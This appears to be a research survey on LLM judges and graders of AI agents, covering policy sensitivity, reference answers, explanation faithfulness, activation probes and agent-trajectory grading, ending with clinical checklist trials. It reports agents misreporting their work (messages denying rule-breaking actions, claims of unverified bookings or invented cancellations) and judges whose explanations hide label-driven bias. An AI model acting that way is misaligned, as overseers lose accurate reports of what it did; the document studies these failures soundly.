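Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found that judges responded much more strongly to changes in policy. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had acted safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes across five judges, all but one went from unsafe to safe, the correct direction under a more lenient policy.

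The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Weng and colleagues deliberately filled half their main sample with cases that people label differently under strict and lenient standards, so even a perfect judge would change many verdicts when the standard changed. A lenient policy also requires only more tolerance, whereas one that labels all self-harm content safe contradicts something specific taught in safety training. Finally, Weng and colleagues checked the direction of the changes but not whether each new verdict was right, so a judge that changed too many verdicts would still do well.

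Weng and colleagues also reworded policies without changing their meaning. For one judge, this changed 10.4% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between identical runs. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front was especially disruptive. They conclude that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but in their own figures the meaningful changes had a much larger effect.

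GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge they tested, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than between identical runs, which disagreed 6.3% of the time. They still classify 31% of its changes after rewording as unreasonable, because the cases were clear and the policies equivalent. But they did not subtract the variation between identical runs from this figure, so these changes may be noise.

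### Is it a mistake to overrule a bad reference?

A natural objection to the swapped-reference experiment is that a sensible grader should reject an absurd reference. A teacher whose answer key listed Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy would suspect a misprint and not fail the students who wrote "Shere Khan". Lee and colleagues reply that the judge's job is to follow its instructions and grade by the reference it receives, however implausible.

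Real references are wrong often enough for the objection to matter. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models, and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3, so a judge that followed it would mark every correct answer wrong.

It is rational for a judge to distrust a reference answer when the reference is more likely to be wrong than the judge is. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's references are wrong, and that a judge answers easy questions correctly 99% of the time. If the two disagree on an easy question, the odds that the reference is wrong are 0.05 × 0.99 to 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5 to 1. On hard questions, where the judge is right only 60% of the time, the odds are about 13 to 1 that the judge is wrong. These figures assume that their mistakes are independent and ignore cases where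 both are wrong. The judges' behavior roughly fits this pattern, since they resisted references most on settled facts and accepted correction on questions they had got wrong.

However, the defense does not fit what GPT-4o did. A judge that distrusted a false reference and graded by the truth would reject the false answer and accept the true one. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o rejected the false answer 86% of the time, but it also rejected the true one 85.5% of the time. Scoring its verdicts against the truth instead of the reference would still give an accuracy of only about 50%, so it was following neither. The defense fits Qwen-2.5-72B somewhat better, because that model accepted most of the true answers.

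Unclear instructions are also only part of the explanation. The standard prompt has no instructions for when the reference looks wrong, so a judge might reasonably assume that truth matters. But GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was still 34.1 points with the modified prompt, which included an explicit instruction to ignore its own knowledge.

It is sometimes hard to say whether the judge made a mistake. Sun and colleagues describe a question about whether people can treat a toothache at home, with "yes" as the reference answer. The candidate answer also said yes, but it recommended sandpaper and motor oil, following a passage that the researchers had deliberately made implausible. Although the answer matched the reference, GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Most people who wanted a grader for medical advice would agree with GPT-4o.

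This was one of the disagreements that contributed to the study's main result for judges. GPT-4o agreed with human graders less (kappa 0.79) than the graders agreed with each other (0.90). The comparison used only 50 examples, so it is weak evidence about how often a judge's beliefs interfere with its grading.

Whether a judge should follow a reference that contradicts its beliefs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. It should follow the reference on counterfactual datasets and on facts that have changed since its training, but not when the reference is false and the evaluation measures how often a model tells the truth.

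*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured how often grading against a reference disagrees with the facts in ordinary question answering. People fact-checked 400 answers from a larger sample. The paper estimates that about 30% of the answers marked wrong against the reference were correct, but only about 4% of those marked right were incorrect. Many of the mismatches came from incomplete reference lists. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is true, while a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is false.

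Feng and colleagues built a grader around this difference. It normally passes an answer that matches the reference, but it marks down any answer that makes a false statement about the thing asked. If the answer doesn't match, the grader consults facts retrieved using only the question, so the answer cannot influence the search. It uses the judge's own knowledge only when those facts do not settle the matter. On new answers, its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight conventional graders.

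This grader is designed to pass a true answer that contradicts a false reference. Passing it would count as an error for Lee and colleagues. The grader also records separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the facts support the answer. A developer can then see when the two results conflict and decide which should count, whereas a single verdict of "incorrect" would hide the conflict.

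## What graders' explanations and internal states reveal

Many judges return a written explanation with each verdict. The explanation shows whether the judge relied on the evidence or on a prior only if it gives the real reason for the verdict. Researchers test this by adding something irrelevant to the prompt, checking whether it changes verdicts, and then seeing whether the explanations mention it.

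### Labels for author and date

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash compare 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt asked for the better response and a brief reason, and it gave each response an invented label. Some labels attributed the response to a human expert, a human, a large language model or an unknown source, and others dated it to 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels within each pair and ran the comparisons again.

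They define two measures:

- The **verdict shift rate** is the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped.
- The **cue acknowledgment rate** is the share of explanations that mention the label as a reason for the verdict.

In practice, they calculate the first measure as a difference:

verdict shift = how often the first response wins with label A − how often it wins with label B

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. This 30-point drop means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and more if some changed in the opposite direction.

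Gemini's shift toward the newer answer was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

On both datasets, both judges favored the human label over the AI label, and the AI label over the unknown source, by 3 to 22 points. The smallest shifts amount to only three or four pairs, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure. With GPT-4o on ELI5, the expert label gained 18 points against an unknown source, while the human label gained 7. This suggests the order is expert, human, AI, unknown, although no test compared the expert and human labels directly.

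The acknowledgment rate was zero in every condition. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

A judge could defend giving some weight to an expert's name, but its explanation should say so. The judges were asked for a brief reason, which may explain some of the omissions. The rate also includes explanations for verdicts that the label did not affect. Even so, the dates determined at least 30% of GPT-4o's verdicts on ELI5, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates.

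### Mentioning a label and being influenced by it

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the date results for five of the judges. Shifts are in percentage points toward the newer response, and mentions are percentages of explanations.

| Judge | Shift, ELI5 | Mentions, ELI5 | Shift, stories | Mentions, stories |
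|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

GPT-4o's figures are the same as in the earlier study, so the new evidence comes from the other judges. Claude 3 Haiku, the sixth judge, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date.

On ELI5, the date appeared often in Gemma's and Qwen's explanations and never in Llama's, but it influenced all three about as much. On the stories, it almost disappeared from Gemma's and Qwen's explanations, yet their shifts stayed near 30 points. Labels for human and AI authorship shifted judgments of the stories by 7 to 45 points, but appeared in no more than 2% of any judge's explanations.

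Ethnicity labels showed the opposite mismatch. Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its ELI5 explanations and Gemma in 25%, but Qwen's verdicts shifted by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0. An auditor who searched the explanations for labels would have flagged ethnicity, which had no consistent effect, and missed the effect of dates on GPT-4o and Llama.

Newer judges also mention things that may not have decided their verdicts. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, paired answers with the same content, except that one also displayed source labels or citations. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited version 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it 51% of the time. Every explanation the researchers checked for these preferences used words about sources or citations, but so did 96.5% of GPT-5.5's explanations for ties and 40% of Claude's. A judge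 may mention citations in order to dismiss them, and counting keywords doesn't separate those mentions from ones that explain the verdict.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They looked only at decisions that changed when one factor changed, and counted a mention only if the model cited that factor as a reason. The seven models they tested decided on job candidates, loans and university admissions, so the results are not about grading. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 points more often when the application indicated a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision had changed.

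In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model described the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable by itself. The models' explanations did include many of the other factors that affected their decisions.

A judge's explanation can also change while its verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judges compare paraphrases of the same summary under different labels. When the verdict didn't change, the explanations still differed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

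These numbers are hard to accept as reported, because two unrelated texts would normally score about 0.5 on this scale. They may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure Tapwal and colleagues also define. Without a figure for how much explanations change after a trivial edit to the prompt, the result is weak evidence that the labels caused the rewriting.

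### Explanations that admit the influence

Some judges openly say that they are deferring. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could use tools to inspect an AI agent's work, and falsely told them that an expert had already reviewed it. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database but still gave the work a failing grade, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

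In another case, the task required three distinct, non-empty macros (short recorded sequences of editing commands). While working, the judge guessed that the reviewer had objected to two trivial macros, but noted that the work met all the stated criteria. In its final explanation, the judge marked the work down because the macros were not meaningful, though the task never required them to be. The judge's working notes link this objection to the reviewer, but someone who read only the final explanation could think it was the judge's own.

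Brown and colleagues had three models classify the correct verdicts that the false review had overturned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached the right conclusion before reversing it in 67% of its cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 75%. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three classifiers, so the 75% figure depends partly on how it classified its own records.

### Preferences that a probe can recover

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 open-weight graders this way. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a grader's activations to predict which of two answers people preferred. Training the probe does not change the grader.

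Their main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. The probe agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on human labels from the same benchmark. Choosing the shorter answer scores about 80% on that benchmark, so a probe could do well by detecting length. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. On pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4%, while the verdicts scored 48.2%. These results suggest that the activations contain some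 information about human preferences beyond the nine features, though other surface features may account for part of it.

The probe's advantage depended heavily on the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the eight benchmarks, with verdicts averaged over both orders.

| Benchmark | Classifier using length alone | Judge's verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
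| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The probe helped little or not at all where length barely predicted the human label. Probes trained on other benchmarks beat the verdict on only one of the eight benchmarks, although a version trained on pooled data gained about 3 points. Probes that detected a general internal record of which answer is better should have transferred more easily, so each probe may partly learn what its own benchmark rewards.

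Mukherjee and Sitaram also predicted that the probe's advantage would disappear when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, because they would have no second answer whose length or position could mislead them. On two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages, the probe did no better than the judges' own scores.

However, those scores were almost uncorrelated with the human scores (−0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other), as were the probe's (0.017 and −0.053). The judges may have lacked the relevant information, or the 80 human scores in each set may have been too few to reveal a correlation. The result is consistent with the prediction but does not show that the absence of surface cues caused the low correlations.

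### Present, influential or used

A probe shows only that information is present. To find out what affects verdicts, Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges as they ran. In one test, they ran a judge on the same two answers in the opposite order and copied its activations at one layer into the original run. The earliest layer where this flipped the verdict was, at the median, 58% of the way through the network. A direct reading of the activations typically did not match the final verdict until 91% of the way through.

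Other edits targeted known biases. Switching off a few attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Deleting a single pattern from the activations also removed the preference for longer answers, but this did not improve agreement with the human labels.

They distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse:

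- Information is **present** if a probe can predict it from the activations. A judge's activations might reveal that an answer is in French even if the language has no bearing on the verdict.
- A part of the computation **influences** the verdict if editing it changes the verdict.
- The judge **used** the information if it relied on it to reach its verdict in an ordinary, unedited run.

The probes show that the judges' internal states contain information about human preferences, and the edits show that certain layers and components influence the verdict, including those that carry position and length bias. Neither shows that the judges used the preference information that the probes recovered. An edit can also put a model in a state that it would not have reached by itself, so flipping a verdict shows what could change it but not necessarily what decided it.

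The same caution applies to the vision judges that answered a question correctly but graded it wrongly. Their answers show that they could produce the relevant fact, but don't show whether they consulted it when grading.

When a judge gives a reason for its verdict, it describes the answer and also claims that the quality it describes decided the verdict. "This answer is clearer" may be a true description even if the judge chose the answer because of its date.

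### Auditing graders by reading their explanations

Explanations are still worth reading because an auditor can check them for errors. The auditor can find the unstated requirement about macros by comparing the explanation with the task, and a false statement about an image by looking at the image. But an explanation that passes these checks may leave out what decided the verdict.

An auditor can test whether author labels influence verdicts by running each pair again with the labels swapped. The auditor can then read the explanations for the verdicts that changed, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and see whether any cite the label.

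This method finds only the factors that someone thinks to test. Arcuschin and colleagues partly address the problem by having a language model propose factors from a sample of the inputs. Their system found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that earlier manual studies had not covered.

Probes can also indicate which judgments need human review. On adversarial LLMBar, the probe's confidence was a good guide to which of its predictions were right, while the judges' own confidence was a worse than random guide to which of their verdicts were right. But a probe requires the model's activations and human labels from similar items. Developers who use a closed model through its public interface usually have only the verdicts and explanations, so their practical test is to change the input.

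## Graders of agents that read the report and not the result

An agent's results are often in files, databases or running programs that the grader never sees. The grader may instead see the trajectory, a step-by-step record of the agent's actions and their outputs. Or it may see only the agent's closing message to the user, in which case it is grading the agent's account of its own work.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a flight booking without taking snapshots to see the resulting pages. It never verified the booking, but it told the user that the process was complete and both flights were in the calendar. A grader that checked only the calendar might have taken the entries as confirmation of the booking.

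### What a closing message leaves out

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents followed a bank's conduct rules. Agents broke a rule in 287 episodes. Two LLM judges that could see the executed actions agreed that in 26.1% of these episodes, about 75, the agent's message denied the action it had carried out. A reviewer who saw only the messages would have recorded these episodes as correct refusals. The opposite error, an explicit claim of completion with no matching action, occurred in only 0.1% of all episodes, so a reviewer looking for exaggerated success would have found almost nothing.

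Other faults leave no mark on the message at all. An agent that refunds the right amount but skips the eligibility check writes the same reply as one that did the check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on such cases with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent produced correct runs, and the researcher inserted one fault at a time into copies of them. The measure compares each faulty run with its original:

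paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge with 14 billion parameters was given only the customer's request and the final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. Its paired discrimination was zero, as it must be when the judge receives the same text both times. The flags depended on the kind of request. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in three kinds of case where the agent had to escalate the request.

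When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It did worse on real mistakes. Mohammadi had the model run the support desk itself for 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker found mistakes in 13. The judge that saw every step caught 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and ended with a reply that read as if the problem had been resolved.

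### The file that the agent never opened

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) shows how convincing such a reply can be. An agent was asked whether anyone had created a certain page in a company's Confluence wiki on a given day. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that it did not exist, citing a meeting and a different page. Flynt gave the question and the agent's answer to two judges. ChatGPT-5.5 scored the answer 0.85 and Kimi-K2.6 scored it 0.90. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date", although the judge had no record of what the agent had checked.

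A single case can show that this kind of error happens, but it gives little support to Flynt's suggestion that the failure is common. He chose the case to illustrate his own evaluation tool, and he gives judges' scores for only one of his three worked examples. The judges had no way to look for the page, so in medicine's terms their error was system-related rather than faulty data gathering. The case does not show what they would have done with the agent's search record.

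Flynt's tool gave this answer 0.000 for correctness because the page existed. A judge with a reference answer could have found the same error without the search record. The record mattered for a separate trajectory score of 0.273, which measures how well the agent searched. That score would matter more if the agent had guessed correctly, because checking the guess against a reference answer would not have revealed the missing search.

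### Coded checks and a judge with screenshots

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, gave the judge much more information. It has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Each task has coded checks that read the application's state after the agent finishes. In a spreadsheet task, for example, the code opens the saved workbook and reads the cells.

People assessed the agents' completed runs on a sample of 120 tasks. The coded checks and an LLM judge then scored the same runs against the same checklists. For each checklist item, the judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to pick the steps most likely to contain evidence. It then scored the item from the screenshots of those steps, retrieving more if needed.

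| Agreement with the human verdicts | Coded checks | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks, of 120 | 113 (94%) | 95 (79%) |
| Checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because a task succeeds only if every check passes. The benchmark's tasks average about seven checks, so one misread check can reverse the verdict on a run that the judge otherwise assessed correctly.

Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of case in which the methods give different results. In the first, the error is hard to see. An agent typed "alpha beta" into one spreadsheet cell when the task called for "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells, and the two look nearly the same on screen. Formatting applied to the wrong selection and edits inside a half-collapsed panel are similarly hard to spot. In the second, the evidence is not on the screen. A terminal window shows only a few lines at a time,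 so an error message may have scrolled out of view, and a screenshot does not show that an output file is missing.

More screenshots might not help in either case. The comparison therefore mainly measures how much a judge loses by seeing pictures of the result instead of the result itself, and does not show that the judge ignored evidence it had.

The comparison also favors code because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with requirements that code could not fully check, such as an arrow in a diagram connecting the right two boxes. For tasks like those, a judge that looks at the picture may be the only automatic option.

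The coded checks also needed a lot of repair. On the same 120 tasks, the original versions agreed with people 85.2% of the time, or on about 102 tasks, only about 7 more than the judge. To find the faults, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simpler tasks and compared the checks' results with an LLM evaluator's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checks caused 76 of these disagreements. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76.

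In one of those runs, an agent had correctly tagged three photographs, but the code marked four of the ten items as failed because it looked for the tags in a database file where the application no longer kept them. The LLM evaluator got all ten right. A programmer's outdated assumption can cause errors in a coded check much as a prior can in a judge's verdict, but someone can find the faulty line and correct it for every later run.

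### Ten fixes that an agent declared

Agents also report on their work to other agents. On one 19-agent platform, a coordinating agent tells the others that it has fixed defects and that the fixes have passed its checks. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, reviewed 179 of these announcements, found ten distinct claims that the agent had changed a particular file, and searched the code for each claimed change.

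They found the described safeguard in the named file in six cases. The other four are less damning than a 40% failure rate suggests:

- In two cases, the safeguard was in a different file.
- In one, it was in a file with the right name, but in a directory outside the search.
- In one, the safeguard was within the searched files after all, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own failing verdict.

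None of the four cases clearly shows that the agent never made the fix it announced, although a safeguard found elsewhere might have existed before the announcement. Lei and Lei also treat the fact that nobody had modified the file since the announcement as evidence against three claims. But the timestamps would be the same if the agent had made the fix before announcing it.

With only ten claims, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 26% to 88%. The researchers run both the platform and the agent that made the announcements, and they checked only that the code was present, not that it worked. The study is more useful for showing where a grader should look. A grader that trusted the announcements would have approved all ten fixes, while one that opened only the named files would have rejected at least two safeguards that existed elsewhere.

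### Hiding part of the trajectory

A grader may receive a shortened trajectory because the full one is too long, or because another agent did part of the work and returned only its result. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how the shortening affects verdicts. They took recorded runs from four benchmarks and hid part of each run in three ways. They merged several operations into one high-level action, replaced a stretch of work with a delegated task and its result, or cut the early history and left a marker in its place. Seven models judged each run in full, with the part hidden, and with it restored.

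Of the verdicts that were correct on the full run, 31.0% became wrong or unusable when operations were merged, 30.9% when work was delegated, and 20.3% when early history was missing. The table breaks these percentages down by how the grader worked.

| Grader's procedure | Operations merged | Work delegated | Early history cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict directly | 16.4 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| May request the hidden steps | 25.0 | 23.6 | 18.2 |
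| Assesses its evidence, then gives a verdict | 34.5 | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| Assesses its evidence, then audits the verdict | 49.3 | 50.2 | 30.7 |

When operations were merged, the direct graders lost fewer of their initially correct verdicts than the graders that first assessed their evidence. Nearly all the direct graders' losses were wrong verdicts (15.8% of the initially correct ones), while the graders that assessed their evidence first gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% of cases and no verdict in 24.0%. The lower total does not make the direct graders more reliable, because declining to decide may well be the right response when the decisive steps are hidden. The procedures also started from different sets of correct verdicts.

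Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, but some of these would have come back anyway. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, asking the graders again with the steps still hidden recovered 23% to 33%. Restoring only the order and names of the actions recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. The missing content therefore accounts for much of the loss, but some of it arises because verdicts can change when the graders are asked again.

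The researchers counted correct verdicts that were lost but not wrong ones that became right, so overall accuracy probably fell by less than these percentages. Cutting the early history also removes more than summarizing it would, since a good summary could keep the step that decides the verdict.

### How graders gather their own evidence

Some graders go and look at the result themselves. You and colleagues call this approach agent-as-a-judge and describe it as a loop. At each step t, the grader has a record s of its findings so far, chooses an action a, and receives an observation o. It then updates the record:

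sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

When the loop ends, the grader derives its verdict from the final record.

Suppose an agent reports that it has moved every overdue invoice to an archive folder and emailed the list to the accounting department. A grader of this kind might proceed as follows:

1. It splits the task into claims it can check, for instance that every overdue invoice is in the archive and that the email went out with the list attached.
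2. It picks a source for each claim, such as the invoice database, the folder or the mail server's log.
3. It queries the first source and records that the database lists 47 overdue invoices.
4. It counts the files in the archive, finds 46, and changes its plan to look for the missing one.
5. It stops when it has settled every claim or used up its budget, and gives a verdict based on what it recorded.

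Existing graders differ in how they decide to use a tool. Some follow fixed rules, such as always running the code for a programming task. Others reason from the prompt and use a tool only when the evidence looks weak. More adaptive graders choose the next check based on the last result, or run new tests to produce new evidence. Checking only when the evidence looks weak requires fewer checks, but it is risky for a grader that judges from priors, because a convincing report is the least likely to trigger a check.

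Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured in *AJ-Bench* how much judges improve when they can use tools to inspect the evidence. They collected 516 records of agents' work on 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state so that the judge could inspect it. With tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

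These gains are large, but F1 overstates how well lenient graders perform. If half the runs in a set succeeded, a grader that passed every run would score about 67. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 67.5 and 67.3 on the file and database sets, which are roughly balanced between successes and failures. Its largest gains came on office tasks, including 31 points on presentations. Tools did not fully make up for a weaker model, since Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1, higher than GPT-5-mini with them.

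You et al. found no uniform advantage for graders of this kind on three standard benchmarks of paired answers. On JudgeBench, the best of them scored 66.7%, and the best ordinary reasoning grader scored 67.7%. Such benchmarks supply fixed answers and only partly test whether a grader can find missing evidence, so this result is less contradictory than it seems.

### Cost and incomplete search

Every query takes money and time, and both add up when each check has to wait for the last. Shi and colleagues tested 13 models as ordinary judges, but their budget limited the main tests with tools to two models. They also gave each office run its own cloud machine. Delay matters most when verdicts have to keep pace with training or moderation.

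Extra work by a grader helps only if it adds new information. Raising the limit on interactions with the environment improved DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on every type of task that Shi and colleagues tried, with the largest gains at low limits. More reasoning improved scores less reliably. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. In Mohammadi's study, a majority vote over three runs tripled the time per case without a measurable gain, mostly because all three runs missed the same faults.

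A grader also has to decide when it has examined enough evidence. It may stop when its plan is complete, when several judges agree, or when its verdict stops changing, but You et al. caution that none of these signals shows that its confidence is justified. Deciding when to stop is hardest when the right finding is that something is absent, because an empty search result may mean only that the grader looked in the wrong place.

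Flynt's tests of an agent suggest that such searches can make answers less accurate. On 39 questions about whether an expected follow-up had happened, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.359 for correctness with search tools and 0.487 without them. A grader that must confirm that no overdue invoices remain has much the same task.

Collecting the evidence before the grader starts can reduce the searching. *Claw-Eval* (2026) assembles the record of the agent's actions, logs from the outside services the agent called, and a snapshot of the final state. It adds the grading scripts only after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot read them while it works. A grader can also report that the evidence does not settle the question. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes obligations that an agent satisfied, violated or left unresolved. In one test, independent checks agreed with the system on all 30 complete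 runs.

### Having access to evidence and using it

A tool helps only if the grader uses it, and some models use tools much better than others. In Sheshanarayana and Goli's study, some graders could request hidden steps. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against malicious instructions, Gemini-3.7-Flash lost 3.4% of its correct verdicts when operations were merged and it could request the hidden steps, and 6.4% when it gave a verdict directly. GPT-OSS-120B lost 55.7% when it could request them and 15.1% when it could not. These rates do not show whether GPT-OSS-120B failed to ask, asked for the wrong steps, or declined to give a verdict.

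Even a grader that has all the steps in its prompt may not compare them with the agent's message. In one of Mohammadi's conditions, the agent followed the procedure correctly but added an invented claim to its reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order," when no step involved a subscription. The judge that had caught every skipped check reviewed the steps, found them in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

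The judge missed the invented sentence in 41 of 50 cases. In 11 of those 41, it mentioned the sentence but accepted it. It flagged one wording, an apology that offered a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 cases. These figures come from one fairly small model and four wordings, so larger judges may do better.

What a grader is asked to check also affects which faults it catches. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step but asked only whether the reply was sound, its paired discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 1.00 to 0.69. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a judge caught an agent falsely stating in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, when its tool call contained no attachment. That judge had a specific criterion for the attachment, which may have led it to check the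 tool call.

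## Trials of checklists and forced consideration in clinicians

More specific instructions helped Mohammadi's judge catch faults, and medical researchers have tested for years whether comparable instructions make doctors more accurate. In most of their trials, some doctors or students diagnose cases with a checklist or set procedure, and others diagnose the same cases without one.

### Four kinds of remedy

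Hartigan and colleagues cite a study by Haynes in which a surgical safety checklist reduced complications and deaths in hospital. But a surgical team can see whether someone has carried out a step on the list, while diagnostic checklists often include steps nobody can observe, such as considering another explanation.

Remedies for diagnostic error take four main forms. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* (Chew, van Merriënboer and Durning, 2016) reproduces several published versions.

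- **General checklists** apply to any patient. One by Ely and colleagues tells doctors to take their own history, pause before deciding and ask what the worst-case scenario is. Another, by Graber and colleagues, includes the question "Did I read the X-ray myself?"
- **Content checklists** name possible diagnoses for a particular complaint, such as breathlessness.
- **Cognitive forcing strategies** make the doctor switch to deliberate analysis in situations where intuition often fails. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray of a hand must look for a second.
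- **Structured reflection** takes the doctor through the case again in writing. In an 11-step procedure by Mamede and colleagues, the doctor lists the findings that support the first diagnosis, those that contradict it, and those that it predicts but that are absent. The doctor then does the same for each alternative and ranks them all.

These forms overlap, since a general checklist becomes a forcing strategy if the doctor cannot continue without completing it. Only a content checklist supplies medical knowledge, while the others guide doctors in using what they already know.

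### "Consider the opposite"

Forced consideration has roots in social psychology. In an early experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two supposed studies of whether it deters crime, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a remedy for bias in two experiments, one on how people evaluate new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite possibility, or gave them materials that made it more noticeable. They told other participants only to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. One likely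 reason is that people who already think they are being fair see nothing to change, whereas "consider the opposite" gives them something specific to do.

Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe a prompt that asks people who have just evaluated a study whether they would have rated its methods as highly if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Similar prompts have reduced overconfidence, anchoring and hindsight bias. Axt and To list several possible explanations: people may average the two possibilities, become less certain, or judge each outcome by how easily they can imagine it.

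The first two explanations suggest that the technique may not transfer well to diagnosis. Averaging two guesses of a piano's weight often gives a more accurate estimate, but a doctor choosing between pneumonia and a blood clot can't average the two. A doctor who feels less certain still doesn't know which diagnosis is right.

Axt and To describe an experiment in which participants saw data showing no link between firefighters' willingness to take risks and their success. Participants who had to explain two possible relationships read the data more accurately than those who explained only one, but a follow-up suggested that this helps only when the alternative is plausible. A doctor who cannot think of a plausible second diagnosis may therefore gain little from being told to consider one.

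### Trials of forcing tools

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a mnemonic called SLOW. Its letters prompt doctors to ask whether they are sure, look for what is lacking, consider the opposite and think of the worst case. Participants, from medical students to senior doctors, worked online through ten short cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. After each case, the intervention group had to complete a checklist based on the mnemonic before continuing.

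That group got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more. The researchers had hoped for an improvement of 10 percentage points, or one case in ten, which lies outside this interval, though a smaller benefit remains possible.

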